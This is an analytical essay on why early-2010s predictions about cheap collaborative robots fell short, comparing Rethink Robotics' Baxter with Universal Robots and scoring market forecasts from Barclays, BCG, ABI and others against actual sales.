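# Why early-2010s predictions about cheap general-purpose collaborative robots missed

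## The case made in 2012 for cheap robots that work beside people

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is a robot arm built to share a workspace with people, usually by limiting its force and speed. Around 2012, roboticists, consultancies and banks predicted that cheap cobots, which ordinary workers could teach by hand, would soon spread through factories of every size. The best known was Baxter, a two-armed machine from Rethink Robotics, roboticist Rodney Brooks's Boston company. Rethink closed in 2018, and by 2025 cobot sales were about a tenth of the boldest forecast.

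Investors and engineers now make similar forecasts about humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people, move on legs or wheels, and are meant to do jobs designed for people. Much of their confidence comes from embodied AI, which perceives and acts in the physical world through a robot body. Whether the older prediction failed for reasons that still apply depends on exactly what it claimed, and that claim makes sense only in light of how factories used robots before Baxter.

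### Factory robots around 2010

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable arm or similar machine for automated production. The formal definition, maintained by the international standards body ISO (2021), covers the arm and its controller but not the end effector, which is the gripper, suction cup or tool at the end of the arm. The distinction matters commercially because the arm alone does nothing useful. Somebody has to choose or make a gripper, build fixtures that hold each part in a known place, write the program, connect the arm to the machines around it and assess the hazards. This work is called integration, and a firm that designs and installs working robot systems for factories is called an integrator. *World Robotics 2021 Industrial Robots* (2021), from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), describes two common ways factories get robots. The producer sells the arm to the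 user, who may hire an integrator to install it, or the integrator buys the arm and delivers a finished system.

Conventional arms worked by position control, in which the controller drove the arm to set coordinates whatever stood in the way. Factories therefore kept them in glass cages or behind laser "light curtains", according to Bend Bulletin's *A robot with a reassuring face, aimed at the workplace* (2012). The barrier was a particular nuisance in a small shop. Workers there need to carry materials to and from the machine and adjust it through the day, according to the Wired essay *Better Than Human* (2012).

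Conventional robots were also slow to program. Vanguard Plastics, a 30-person moulding firm in Connecticut that tried out Baxter in 2012, already owned 24 of them. MIT Technology Review's *This Robot Could Transform Manufacturing* (2012) reported that they were fast and accurate, but that each took up to a day to program and its gripper would close on empty air all day if anything was out of line. *Light robots*, from the European Union's research information service CORDIS, put the usual time to write the control software at a week. Julie Shah, who studied factory robots at MIT, told MIT Technology Review that a company also had to arrange for materials to arrive in a certain way and design the whole factory infrastructure around the robot. Reprogramming often required outside consultants.

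Estimates of the cost of integration varied a good deal. World Robotics' *Executive Summary* (2013), the federation's annual statistics, put the value of complete systems at about three times that of the robots alone, which makes integration roughly twice the price of the arm. Machine Design's *Baxter* (2012) gave three to five times the hardware price. Brooks (2011), in *Extremely Agile, Adaptive, Responsive and Robust Manufacturing*, gave five to ten times, though he was about to sell a product meant to address the problem. Launch coverage often confused the arm's list price with the installed cost, which is the robot plus all its integration, but the two differ widely even at the federation's lower ratio. Dividing the federation's market totals for 2012 by the 159,346 robots sold that year gives about $55,000 for an average arm and $163,000 for an average system. A small firm with one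 job to automate faced something like the larger sum.

The buyers were mostly large firms, very often carmakers. The federation estimated that at least 1.235 million robots were in use at the end of 2012. About 40 per cent of that year's new robots went to the car industry. In the United States, the car industry had 1,091 robots for every 10,000 employees, against 76 in the rest of manufacturing. Other manufacturers often produced too little, or changed products too often, to recover the cost of setting up robots.

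### What Rethink promised at the launch

Brooks had directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, before he started Rethink in 2008. The company had raised $62 million by the time it unveiled Baxter on 18 September 2012.

Baxter had a screen with cartoon eyes for a face, five cameras, a ring of sonar sensors to detect people, and two arms with seven joints each. Each arm could lift five pounds (2.3 kg) and moved at up to one metre a second when empty. The joints used series elastic actuators, in which a spring sits between the motor and the load. The spring softens impacts, and the control system uses its deflection to measure the force on the joint, so the arm can stop when it meets something unexpected. Brooks liked to demonstrate this by putting his own head in the way. Rethink called the robot a humanoid, although it stood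 on a pedestal and could not travel by itself.

Rethink claimed in its press release, which the robotics blog Hizook printed in full, that low-skilled workers could train Baxter to do a task in less than 30 minutes. It said the robot could be working on the factory floor less than an hour after being unpacked, needed no cage, and could move between tasks over a day or a week. The list price was $22,000, "with zero integration required".

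That last phrase was never quite true, because some integration was still needed. Xconomy's *Rod Brooks and Rethink Reveal an Industrial Robot for the Masses* (2012) noted that the price included a software subscription and a warranty but not the base or the hands. A buyer who chose suction cups also had to connect an air supply. These additions were small compared with the cost of a conventional system. Rethink also estimated that Baxter could work for the equivalent of about $4 an hour. Machine Design gave the robot's rated life as 6,500 hours, a little over three years of single shifts, so the $22,000 price alone came to about $3.40 an hour. That left only about 60 cents an hour for grippers, a pedestal, repairs and staff time.

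The method of teaching Baxter impressed visitors most. In a demonstration for Xconomy, Brooks used buttons and dials on the robot's arm to pick an operation from a menu, guided the arm by hand over a part, and pressed a button to close the fingers. He then moved the arm to another spot and opened them. After a little training, Baxter repeated the sequence alone, and if someone shifted the part on the table, the arm felt around for it.

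Rethink advertised this behaviour as "common sense". Hizook's interviewer told Brooks that the phrase was close to meaningless, and Brooks agreed that he did not mean human-like understanding. He explained that when a worker closed the gripper on an object during training, the software registered the force on the fingers and classed the step as a grasp. When the robot later ran the job, it would not go on to the next step unless it detected something in the gripper, whereas a conventional robot would have continued with an empty one.

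There was only a little evidence that all this worked in a real factory. Brooks said that his team had taken Baxter into plants it had never seen and had the robot doing a useful task an hour later. Rethink's own engineers did that work, but he added that line workers could program simple tasks within minutes of being shown how. Chris Budnick, Vanguard's president, supported this claim, saying that shipping and receiving staff had no trouble setting Baxter to move parts from a conveyor to a table. He planned to have a conventional robot put stacks of 20 plastic cups on a conveyor and Baxter feed them into a bagging machine. Vanguard was small, but it already had 24 robots on its factory floor, so it was hardly typical of the firms that Rethink said had never been able to afford one.

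### Others who shared the vision

The idea was older than Baxter. In SMErobot, a European project that ran from March 2005 to May 2009, research institutes and Europe's five largest robot makers worked together to develop robots for small and medium-sized firms. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* describes the goal as a robot that workers could show what to do, that could safely share their workplace, and that a factory could "simply plug and produce". The partners hoped for installation within three days at no more than a third of the usual price. Rethink's later promise of one hour was far more ambitious. The SMErobot partners demonstrated working prototypes in small woodworking, foundry, forging and metal-parts businesses.

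President Obama announced the National Robotics Initiative in June 2011, with investments of up to $50 million, according to CRA's *National Robotics Initiative* (2011). *Supporting the President's National Robotics Initiative*, a White House post by Kalil and Thorpe, described the initiative's focus as robots that work with or beside people, and put the productivity of manufacturing workers first among the applications. *The Road to Cutting-Edge Robots*, a later White House post by Kalil and Kumar, had a photograph of Baxter at the top.

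Established manufacturers were developing similar robots. MIT Technology Review's *Meet the Other Robots Set to Invade Manufacturing* described two-armed machines from ABB, Kawada and Motoman, although ABB said it had no plans to sell its own. The Danish firm Universal Robots already offered an arm that needed no safety cage. The robotics federation expected simple, low-priced and collaborative robots to increase sales to small companies, but it forecast growth of only 6 per cent a year for the whole robot market.

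### The prediction as an argument

Every step of the case appears in the launch material, though nobody in 2012 set it out as a list of premises. The steps are put in order below.

1. The robot is cheap. A small firm can afford the installed cost as well as the list price, because there is almost no integration to pay for.
2. It is safe without a cage. People can work within its reach while it runs.
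3. It is precise enough. Its repeatability, meaning how closely it returns to the same position each time, is adequate for a large share of the jobs that factories still do by hand, and cameras and force sensing make up for the rest.
4. It is general-purpose, because anyone can teach it new jobs. A worker with no training in robotics can move it from one task to another in minutes.
5. Small factories want this. Enough of them have suitable work, and will pay for a machine that does it.

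Therefore robots of this kind will spread widely and soon.

The conclusion holds only if all five premises are true of the same robot, in the same factory, on the same job. The premises also depend on one another. The robot is cheap to install because it needs no cage or programmer. Quick teaching makes short production runs worthwhile, and Brooks told Xconomy that it would pay to put Baxter on a task for just two hours. If one premise fails, others can fail with it. For example, if the arm is not accurate enough for a job, the factory has to build a fixture to guide the part into place, which means paying for integration again.

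The "widely and soon" part of the prediction rested largely on an analogy with the personal computer. In his 2011 slides, Brooks described computing as moving from large organisations to individuals, and wrote that industrial robots had yet to exploit the microprocessor. Tony Fadell, who had led development of the iPod and iPhone at Apple, called Baxter "a true Macintosh moment for the robot world". Brooks also cited the growth in the number of home robots, from none in June 2002 to more than five million in January 2010. This showed that untrained people would buy a robot that worked out of the box. But a robot vacuum cleaner does one job and never has to grasp anything, so its sales were weak evidence about a machine meant to handle objects in many different jobs.

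The potential market was large. Scientific American's *Need a Hug?* gave Rethink's target as the 300,000 American manufacturers with fewer than 500 employees. If one in ten had bought a single Baxter, Rethink would have sold 30,000 robots, more than the 22,414 industrial robots that suppliers shipped to the United States in 2012.

### The weak points Brooks named himself

Brooks was more candid about Baxter's limits than much of the coverage. He told Xconomy that conventional manufacturers would be right to call Baxter less precise than their robots, but he thought precision was the wrong test. Baxter still worked after someone had moved it ten centimetres, whereas a conventional robot failed after one millimetre. The industry judged robots by speed and repeatability, and he wanted it to judge Baxter by adaptability, flexibility and ease of use. He also wondered aloud whether the world was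 ready for a new category of product.

His answer deals only with errors in the part's position. A camera can find a part that has shifted by ten centimetres, but finding it does not help an imprecise arm seat it in a slot with a millimetre to spare. How much this mattered depended on how many jobs could tolerate imprecision. Henrik Christensen, a roboticist with no ties to Rethink, thought many could. Georgia Tech's *How Rethink Robotics Built Its New Baxter Robot Worker* (2013) records his view that tasks needing neither great speed nor precision were "begging to be automated".

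When Hizook asked how a robot without a cage could satisfy existing safety rules, Brooks replied that the whole area was "in flux", since the standards were written for big, position-controlled arms. He said that factories could do their own safety analysis in the meantime and that the results so far were promising. That was probably a fair account of the position in 2012, but it meant that a customer might have to do engineering work that "zero integration" seemed to rule out.

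Brooks also set modest limits on what the robot would do. His slides assigned robots "the simple cases of the simple tasks". Baxter had no true wrist, because one would have cost too much. Xconomy reported that Rethink planned to add other abilities through later software, such as lifting a box with two arms, pressing buttons, and cooperating with weighing and testing machines. At launch, the claim to general-purpose use therefore depended partly on future updates. A year later, Brooks said people were still better at quality assurance and small assembly, according to MIT News' *Professor emeritus Rodney Brooks refines the sequel to iRobot*. In October 2012, Machine Design had listed inspection and light assembly among Baxter's expected jobs.

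Brooks knew that small firms might be hard to persuade, because their owners and managers expected any robot to require expensive consultants and constant maintenance. He recalled a plastics-factory manager whose face fell when an engineer pushed a working Baxter half a foot to one side, because the man assumed that someone would have to teach it the task again. Large companies were interested, but they bought robots by the dozen and wanted long trials first. At the launch, Rethink had built fewer than a dozen Baxters and was still debugging the software, and Brooks said he did not know how well the robot would sell. He told MIT Technology Review that it was "going to be a revolution", though he did not know exactly where it would go.

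## Which forecasts missed, and by how much

Within a few years of Baxter's launch, market researchers and bank analysts were publishing sales forecasts for cobots as a whole. Barclays made the boldest, expecting annual sales to rise from $116 million in 2015 to $11.5 billion in 2025, according to TRT World's *Global robot market set for massive increase* (2016). A slide reproduced by the German trade magazine Computer&AUTOMATION showed the Barclays forecast in units, with annual sales rising from a few thousand cobots to around 700,000 in 2025. Makers actually shipped about 57,000 that year, for a little over $1.2 billion.

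Other forecasts did much better. In 2015 the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) expected about four million industrial robots to be in use by 2025, and there were five million. The two results are compatible because Barclays and BCG forecast different quantities, which press coverage often confused.

### What each forecast counted

Barclays' forecast covered only cobots, while BCG's forecast of four million covered all industrial robots. TRT World reported the Barclays numbers correctly but wrote in its introduction that "the global robot market" would grow tenfold by 2025. Barclays had forecast nearly hundredfold growth in cobots, which were then a tiny part of that market.

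Barclays forecast annual shipments, while BCG forecast operational stock, meaning the number of robots in use at a given date. Stock changes slowly because most of the robots in it were installed in earlier years. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, just over 600,000 of the five million robots in use in 2025 were installed that year. A few years of weak sales can therefore cause a much smaller error in a stock forecast than in a forecast of one year's sales.

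Revenue figures depend on the price of robots as well as the number sold, and on which products the analyst includes. The market research firm ABI Research valued the market for cobot arms at $711 million in 2019, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *The Collaborative Robot Market Will Exceed US$11 Billion by 2030* (2019). Including software and end effectors raised that figure to just over $1 billion, and raised ABI's forecast for 2030 from $11.8 billion to $24 billion.

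The worst confusion concerned BCG's claim about work. In *Industries and Economies Leading the Robotics Revolution*, BCG's own account of the study, Zinser, Rose and Sirkin assumed that robots would come to do a quarter or more of the factory work that machines are able to do, up from around 11 per cent at the time. They called this a "conservative assumption" and used it as an input to BCG's model of labour costs to calculate the resulting savings. Modern Machine Shop's *Robotics Will Power the Next Productivity Surge in Manufacturing* reported the quarter as BCG's estimate for 2025, though it kept the phrase "automatable tasks". By September 2015, that qualification was also missing from Consultancy.uk's headline, *Robots will perform 25% of industrial work by 2025* (2015).

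The headline version, that robots would do a quarter of all the work, is hard to believe. Factories worldwide had 177 robots for every 10,000 employees in 2024, or one for every 56 workers, according to Plastech's *Automotive leads new installs*. Each robot would have to do as much work as 19 people to reach a quarter of the total. BCG's narrower claim may have come true, but the robotics federation counts robots, not tasks, so there is no obvious figure to check it against.

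### Cobot sales from 2017 to 2025

Most of the cobot counts come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which collects figures from robot suppliers and national associations, and from Interact Analysis, a British market research firm.

Plastech reported the federation's counts for 2017 and 2024, and Statzon reported those for 2021 and 2022. The 2023 count is from IFR's *Collaborative Robots*. Statista's *Collaborative robots' installations worldwide between 2017 and 2020* gives about 22,000 installations for 2020, which is consistent with the federation's earlier and later figures. The cobot shares for 2020 and 2021 are the cobot counts divided by the regional installation totals in *World Robotics 2024* (Müller, 2024).

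Industry Insider's *Overall cobot sales hit record high in 2021 at 31,325 units* gave Interact's count for 2021 and put that year's growth at 45 per cent. For 2025, Automation.com's *Strong 17.3% Growth Forecast for Collaborative Robot Shipments from 2025-30* (2026) gave approximately 57,000 units, up 14.5 per cent from 2024, and Industrial Technology's *Cobot shipments will more than double by 2030* (2026) gave nearly 58,000. Interact's approximate totals for 2020 and 2024 are calculated from these growth rates.

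| Year | Cobots, IFR series | Share of all industrial robots installed | Cobots, Interact Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11,000 | 2.8% | – |
| 2020 | 22,000 | about 6% | about 21,600 |
| 2021 | 42,000 | about 8% | 31,325 |
| 2022 | 55,000 | 10% | – |
| 2023 | 57,040 | 10.5% | – |
| 2024 | 64,500 | nearly 12% | about 50,000 |
| 2025 | – | – | 57,000–58,000 |

The two series match for 2020, but the federation's count is about 30 per cent higher in both 2021 and 2024. They also differ on whether 2020 was a year of growth. Statista reported that installations rose by about 6 per cent. Interact reported that shipments fell by 5.7 per cent and revenue by 11.3 per cent, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *China and the US Set to Drive Post-COVID Surge in Collaborative Robot Sales* (2021).

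The federation counts arms designed for collaborative use in industry, and treats conventional robots with added safety sensors as an alternative to them. Interact also includes arms in logistics and other fields, which should make its total larger than the federation's, so the gap probably comes from which models each body accepts as cobots or which makers report to it. The gap hardly changes the size of Barclays' miss. If the federation's count for 2025 is also 30 per cent above Interact's, it will be about 75,000, or 11 per cent of what Barclays expected.

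Based on Interact's figures, China accounted for roughly three-fifths of the worldwide growth in cobot shipments between 2021 and 2025. Its share of shipments rose from 28.9 per cent in 2018 to 49.1 per cent in 2021 and 54.7 per cent in 2025, when Chinese buyers took about 31,000 cobots, twice as many as in 2021. The Americas took 15.9 per cent in 2025, or about 9,000 cobots. In 2012, Rethink had been targeting 300,000 small manufacturers in the United States alone.

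### The scores

Other firms, like Barclays, expected a market of around $10 billion. Research and Markets predicted almost $9 billion by 2025, up from just over $420 million in 2017, according to Assembly's *Global Cobots Market Could be Worth $9 Billion by 2025*. In November 2019 the research firm Tractica was still forecasting $9.7 billion by 2025, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Collaborative Robotics Market Value to Reach $9.7 Billion by 2025* (2019). Reaching that from ABI's figure for 2019 would have required growth of about 55 per cent a year for six years. BI Intelligence, the research arm of Business Insider, expected cobots to rise from 3 per cent of robot sales in 2016 to 34 per cent in 2025, according to Vision Systems Design's *Collaborative robots to boost Internet of Things market growth*.

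ABI Research's *Collaborative Robotics Market Exceeds US$1 Billion by 2020* (2015) forecast that collaborative robot revenue would grow from about $95 million in 2015 to more than $1 billion in 2020. ABI's *SMBs to Drive Collaborative Robotics Growth* (2018) forecast just over $1.23 billion for 2025. ABI's *Industrial Robot Revenue Will Nearly Triple by 2025, Fueled by Chinese Demand* forecast revenue of nearly $45 billion in 2025 for all industrial robots.

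The federation's forecasts covered shorter periods. Bauer (2016), in the *Foreword* to its annual statistics, expected sales of about 413,000 industrial robots in 2019. Müller's regional figures for that year add up to about 376,000.

The forecasts for 2020 can be compared with an estimated cobot revenue of about $630 million that year. This estimate applies Interact's 11.3 per cent fall to ABI's $711 million for 2019, and is rough because it mixes two firms' methods.

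| Forecast | Quantity | Predicted | Outcome | Outcome as share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABI Research, 2015 | Cobot revenue, 2020 | over $1 billion | about $0.63 billion | at most 63% |
| Barclays, 2016 | Cobot revenue, 2020 | $3.1 billion | about $0.63 billion | 20% |
| Barclays, 2016 | Cobot revenue, 2025 | $11.5 billion | $1.2 billion | 10% |
| Barclays, 2016 | Cobots shipped, 2025 | 700,000 | 57,000–58,000 | 8% |
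| Research and Markets | Cobot revenue, 2025 | almost $9 billion | $1.2 billion | 13% |
| ABI Research, 2018 | Cobot revenue, 2025 | $1.23 billion | $1.2 billion | 98% |
| Tractica, 2019 | Cobot revenue, 2025 | $9.7 billion | $1.2 billion | 12% |
| BI Intelligence | Cobot share of robot sales, 2025 | 34% | nearly 12% (2024) | about 35% |
| Bauer, 2016 | All industrial robots sold, 2019 | 413,000 | about 376,000 | 91% |
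| ABI Research | All industrial robot revenue, 2025 | nearly $45 billion | $17.4 billion | 39% |
| BCG, 2015 | All industrial robots shipped, 2025 | over 500,000 | over 600,000 | about 120% |
| BCG, 2015 | All industrial robots in use, 2025 | 4 million | 5 million | 125% |
| BCG, 2015 | Share of automatable tasks, 2025 | at least 25% | no measurement | – |

Collaborative robot revenue passed $1 billion about four years later than ABI forecast in 2015. ABI Research's *Collaborative Robots Pioneer Automation Revolution, Market to Reach US$7.2 Billion by 2030* puts revenue at $970 million for 2023, and *The Global Robotics Market Outlook* (2025), also from ABI, puts it at $1.29 billion for 2024. The 2025 report is also the source of the $17.4 billion figure for all industrial robots.

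The Barclays forecast required growth of about 58 per cent a year for ten years. Actual revenue grew by about 26 per cent a year, which would be excellent in most industries. Compounded over a decade, the forecast rate would make a market 99 times larger, while the actual rate would make it ten times larger.

### Too few robots, at higher prices than expected

Revenue fell short of Barclays' forecast only because makers sold fewer cobots than the bank expected. Its forecast of $11.5 billion from 700,000 robots implied about $16,400 each. In 2016 the bank had put the average price at $24,000, so it evidently expected prices to fall by about a third. Actual revenue per cobot in 2025 was higher than the forecast implied, at about $21,000 on Interact's figures, and ABI put the average selling price at almost $31,600.

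Prices 28 per cent above the forecast may have played some part in the low sales, but they are a weak explanation for sales of one-twelfth of the forecast. China offers a partial test, because makers there fought a price war from 2021 to 2024. Interact estimated that China had 54.7 per cent of cobot shipments in 2025 but only 35 per cent of revenue, which works out at about $13,500 per robot, against about $30,000 elsewhere. Chinese buyers could thus get a cobot for less than Barclays had forecast, but they bought only 31,000 in a year when they installed 354,000 industrial robots in total. These prices cover only the arm, however, and the installed cost may have fallen much less.

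### Why BCG's forecast was too low

In its overview of the study, BCG predicted that the number of robots in use would grow by around 10 per cent a year. According to Consultancy.uk, that meant growth from 1.4 million to four million in 2025. The number actually grew by about 12 per cent a year. BCG's baseline forecast for annual shipments, more than 500,000 by 2025, was also too low, although its "more aggressive" forecast of 700,000 was too high.

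The federation had made a similar error earlier. Soon after Baxter's launch, it forecast growth of 6 per cent a year, which would have taken sales from 159,346 robots in 2012 to about 201,000 in 2016. Müller's figures for 2016 add up to about 297,000.

China accounts for most of BCG's error. Zinser and colleagues expected China and the United States together to take about half of the coming decade's shipments. Consultancy.uk reported BCG's forecast shares by 2025 as slightly over 20 per cent for China and almost 20 per cent for the United States. In 2025, China's share of installations was 59 per cent, and the United States installed almost 38,500 robots, or about 6 per cent. If BCG's national shares applied to its baseline of half a million shipments, it expected around 400,000 robots to go to countries other than China, compared with the roughly 246,000 that did.

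The stock figures also show that BCG was roughly right about the world total but wrong about where the robots would go. Müller put China's stock at 1.76 million robots in 2023, after average growth of 22 per cent a year since 2018, while the global stock had grown by 12 per cent a year to almost 4.3 million. Outside China, the stock grew by about 7 per cent a year, well below BCG's forecast of 10 per cent.

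Conventional robots did better worldwide than BCG expected, so a general unwillingness to invest in automation, or a permanent cut in spending after the pandemic, is unlikely to explain the cobot shortfall. Weak investment outside China may explain some of the shortfall there, but total installations outside China were perhaps 40 per cent below BCG's baseline, while cobot shipments were more than 90 per cent below Barclays' forecast. Factories kept buying robots both inside and outside China, but only about a tenth of the robots sold in either market were cobots.

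### How analysts arrived at their numbers

Universal Robots had revenue of about $61 million in 2015, more than half of the total that Barclays used for the cobot market. According to Robohub, the company's revenue had grown by 91 per cent in a year and its unit sales by about 75 per cent, to 3,500.

Barclays expected sales of collaborative robots to rise from $120 million in 2015 to $3.1 billion in 2020, according to *The $3.1B Collaborative 'Co-Bot' Market Isn't Hazard-Free to Humans* (Bouchard and Belanger Barrette, 2016). That is growth of 92 per cent a year for five years, and the bank expected about 30 per cent a year after that, to reach $11.5 billion. The 2020 forecast looks very like an extension of Universal Robots' recent growth. Whether or not Barclays started from that company's accounts, it assumed that the whole market would grow for five years as fast as its leader just had.

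A high growth rate from a small base is a poor guide to later growth. Universal Robots grew 75 per cent in 2015 by selling about 1,500 more robots than the year before. On Barclays' path, growth of 30 per cent in 2025 would have meant selling about 160,000 more cobots than the year before, an increase almost three times as large as the total number that makers actually sold in 2025. Early customers also tend to be those with the jobs best suited to cobots, so their enthusiasm doesn't reliably indicate how later customers will behave.

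BCG built its forecast from "more than 2,600" combinations of 21 industries, 25 exporting countries and five common robot setups. For each industry, it listed the production tasks and judged which ones a robot could do. It then spread the cost of a robot system over five years to get an hourly cost, and compared that with projected wages. BCG assumed that manufacturers begin to invest heavily once the robot is 15 per cent cheaper than the worker.

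This method is much better than extending a curve, but it depends on the hourly costs. For routine assembly in American electronics plants, BCG put the cost of one of Universal Robots' arms at around $4 an hour, against $24 for a worker. Rethink had claimed about the same hourly cost for Baxter. On those numbers the robot was already 83 per cent cheaper, far past BCG's threshold, and electronics firms should have been replacing assembly workers as fast as they could buy arms. They were not, so either the $4 left out much of the real cost or the robot could do less of the job than BCG thought.

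BCG also surveyed executives, and Modern Machine Shop reported that 72 per cent said their companies would invest in more automation or other advanced manufacturing technology within five years. That could mean buying 3D printers rather than robots. BCG expected many small manufacturers to start using robots, but the survey covered only companies with sales of at least $1 billion, so it did not show what small manufacturers would do.

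Interact relied more on people in the industry. For its January 2021 forecast, it interviewed 30 people at robot companies and their customers, and combined the interviews with company data and estimates of how widely factories and warehouses had adopted cobots. Robot makers know their own orders well, but they hear less from firms that never considered a robot, and they have reason to be optimistic. In June 2016 Stefan Lampa, head of robotics at the German maker Kuka, said that cobots would be "a game-changer" by 2020. TRT World noted that cobot sales were not yet significant for Kuka or the other large manufacturers.

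Short-term forecasts could miss too. RoboticsTomorrow's *COVID-19 To Reduce 2020 Industrial Robot Revenue By >8%* (June 2020) predicted that cobot growth would slow but stay in double digits. By January 2021, Interact was reporting the market's first decline.

Interact then lowered its long-term forecast "considerably", to growth of 15 to 20 per cent a year. Besides the pandemic, it blamed slow uptake outside industry and competition from small conventional robots, including SCARA arms, fast machines that move mainly in a horizontal plane. If unit sales had grown at the new rates, makers would have sold between 45,000 and 54,000 cobots in 2025, slightly fewer than they did. Forecasts based on industry interviews were therefore not bound to be too high, at least once forecasters had five years of disappointing sales to learn from.

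### The forecast that came true

ABI's 2018 forecast of $1.23 billion for 2025 almost exactly matches Interact's figure for that year. The obvious reason is that ABI assumed much slower growth than its rivals. Its forecast implies growth of about 20 per cent a year from $292 million in 2017, whereas Research and Markets assumed nearly 47 per cent over the same period.

But the other numbers in ABI's press release do not fit its forecast of $1.23 billion. ABI also gave a growth rate of 49.8 per cent a year from 2016 to 2025 and predicted "hundreds of thousands of shipments". Growth at that rate from the 2017 base would have produced about $7.4 billion in 2025. At $24,000 per robot, that is around 300,000 cobots, which agrees with the shipment prediction. Even with only 200,000 robots, $1.23 billion comes to about $6,000 each, far below any price in the industry at the time. The growth rate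 and shipment prediction therefore imply a forecast about as wrong as everybody else's, and the $1.23 billion figure, which came true, may have been a mistake or a measure of something narrower.

ABI did not stick to its successful forecast. In August 2019 it forecast revenue of $11.8 billion in 2030, which implied growth of about 29 per cent a year and revenue of $3.3 billion in 2025. In July 2025, ABI estimated that revenue for the year would be $1.68 billion. By that estimate, even the successful forecast was 27 per cent too low. ABI's forecast for industrial robots as a whole was more than twice the outcome.

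When forecasts for one year range from $1.23 billion to $11.5 billion, one of them may well be close by luck. ABI's record falls far short of showing skill, which would take a series of forecasts made by the same method and consistently more accurate than a simple rule such as "growth will halve".

### Whether hype explains the miss

Hype, a common explanation for the failure of cobot forecasts, counts as a cause only if it changed what somebody did. If the word means only that people expected too much, it describes the miss without explaining it. Hype might have affected two groups.

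There is good evidence that optimistic numbers spread easily and lost their qualifications on the way, as BCG's did. Robohub attributed the prediction of tenfold growth, to over $1 billion by 2020, to "multiple pay-for research reports", but its wording was almost identical to ABI's release, so a single forecast may have looked like a consensus. Companies with products to sell helped to circulate the numbers. Bouchard, who presented Barclays' forecast on a General Electric website, was president of Robotiq, which makes robot grippers. Universal Robots' *World Robotics Report 2016 announces collaborative robots as market driver* (2016) presented the federation's forecast of at least 13 per cent annual growth as good news for cobots, although the forecast was for all industrial robots.

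This shows that forecasts circulated, but not that repetition made them too high. Stronger evidence would be analysts copying each other's figures, or the highest forecasts coming from those who gained most from them. There is little evidence in the scores that robot sellers were the main source of exaggeration. The federation represents the industry, and its forecast for 2019 was only about 10 per cent too high, while its earlier one was much too low. The largest error came from a bank that sold no robots, though banks and research firms may benefit from the attention that a striking number attracts.

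Sales totals show no sign that factories bought cobots on exaggerated promises, were disappointed and stopped buying. The strongest evidence of that would be a peak in sales followed by a long decline, though cancelled orders, idle robots and few repeat purchases would also support it. Interact recorded only one fall, in 2020, when the pandemic closed factories and delayed projects, and then growth of 45 per cent the following year. Some buyers were surely disappointed, but too few to stop the market growing. China's price war is a more plausible effect of hype, since it suggests that too many companies had entered the business. Showing that forecasts drew them in would require evidence from their investors, and cheaper cobots should in any case have raised sales.

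Forecasters' excessive optimism can explain Barclays' forecast of 700,000, but not why factories bought nearly ten conventional robots for every cobot in 2025.

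## Rethink Robotics and Universal Robots: why one closed and the other grew

Universal Robots sold its 25,000th cobot in September 2018, a few weeks before Rethink closed. Both companies had offered small and medium-sized factories a light robot that was safe to work beside and easy to program, and Universal Robots' sales show that some buyers wanted one. Rethink's closure may show which features buyers cared about, although the people who designed, financed and sold Baxter explain its failure differently.

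### Rethink from 2008 to 2018

Brooks and Ann Whittaker founded Rethink Robotics in 2008 as Heartland Robotics. It raised $149.5 million, including a final $18 million in August 2017, as Crowe reported in *Inside the Rethink Robotics shutdown* (2018). Its backers included Goldman Sachs, GE Ventures and Jeff Bezos's investment firm. Dan O'Brien, whose company Gibson Engineering sold Rethink's robots until Rethink closed, told Crowe that he had never seen a product get so much publicity.

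Rethink's sales were small compared with the publicity it received. By September 2015, three years after Baxter's launch, it had sold just over 1,000 robots, most of them in the United States and many in universities. At Baxter's list price of $22,000, a thousand robots would have brought in about $22 million, whereas Universal Robots took in $38 million in 2014 alone.

Rethink released a second robot, Sawyer, in 2015. It had one arm instead of two and was smaller, faster and more precise than Baxter. *Cobot Maker Rethink Robotics Shuts Down* (Demaitre, 2018) reports that Baxter had by then become largely a research machine, and that Rethink used Sawyer to present itself as a supplier to industry. Former distributors told Crowe that Sawyer had many of Baxter's problems. One said Rethink described features as finished when they worked only in a narrow range of applications.

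In July 2018 Rethink announced seven new distributors in the United States, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region (Crowe, 2018, *Rethink Robotics closes its doors*). They had little time to sell its robots before the company shut on 3 October, when it had 91 employees.

### Baxter in research laboratories

Baxter did succeed with academic buyers. Stefanie Tellex, a roboticist at Brown University, told Crowe that everyone in robotics research "either has a Baxter or has a friend with a Baxter". She called it the closest thing the field had had to a common platform for handling objects. At Berkeley, Ruzena Bajcsy used Baxters in weekly lab sessions for a course of 150 students. Robohub's *Rethink Robotics closes its doors* (2018) also described students around the world spending countless hours on the robot.

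A common platform helps researchers because one group can run another's software and build on its results. A research group may try dozens of tasks a few times each and can study a missed grasp, whereas a factory usually wants one task done thousands of times and loses money when a grasp fails. Bruce Welty, founder of the warehouse-robot company Locus Robotics, called Baxter "a roboticist's robot, not a tool for a job". Monroe Good, who held the rights to the last 100 Baxters, said he had never tried to sell one to a manufacturer.

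The laboratory sales are weak evidence for the 2012 prediction. Baxter could do many different things when experts programmed it, but Rethink had promised that factory workers could teach it. Total shipments are also a poor measure of adoption because they include Baxters in universities, which are not productive deployments (robots doing routine paid work).

Some of the robots that factories bought also did little work. ASME, the engineering society, interviewed four of Rethink's customers for *Rise and Fall of Rethink Robotics*, and only one was still using its robot. Another never started because the job it had planned for the robot disappeared. Four customers are too few to give a failure rate, but their experience suggests that even factory sales overstate how many robots Rethink put to work.

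### Universal Robots from 2005 to 2018

Universal Robots was founded in 2005 and launched its first arm in 2008, four years before Baxter. The arm resembled a conventional industrial robot but was smaller, slower and less powerful. It had rigid joints and kept the repeatability that factories expected. Sensors in each joint detected collisions, and the motors could stop the arm within milliseconds.

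Universal Robots sold only the arm. Other firms made grippers, cameras and sensors for it, and customers or integrators chose what they needed. Esben Østergaard, a co-founder, described the strategy to ASME as making one product and shipping a lot of it. He said sales grew by 700 per cent a year early on, which is possible only from a very small base.

By 2014 Universal was profitable, but it was looking for a larger partner because ABB, Fanuc, Kuka and Yaskawa were developing cobots. In 2015 Teradyne, a Massachusetts maker of electronic test equipment, bought Universal for $284 million in cash, plus up to $65 million if it met performance targets. Teradyne then negotiated lower prices from suppliers, found second sources for parts and simplified assembly.

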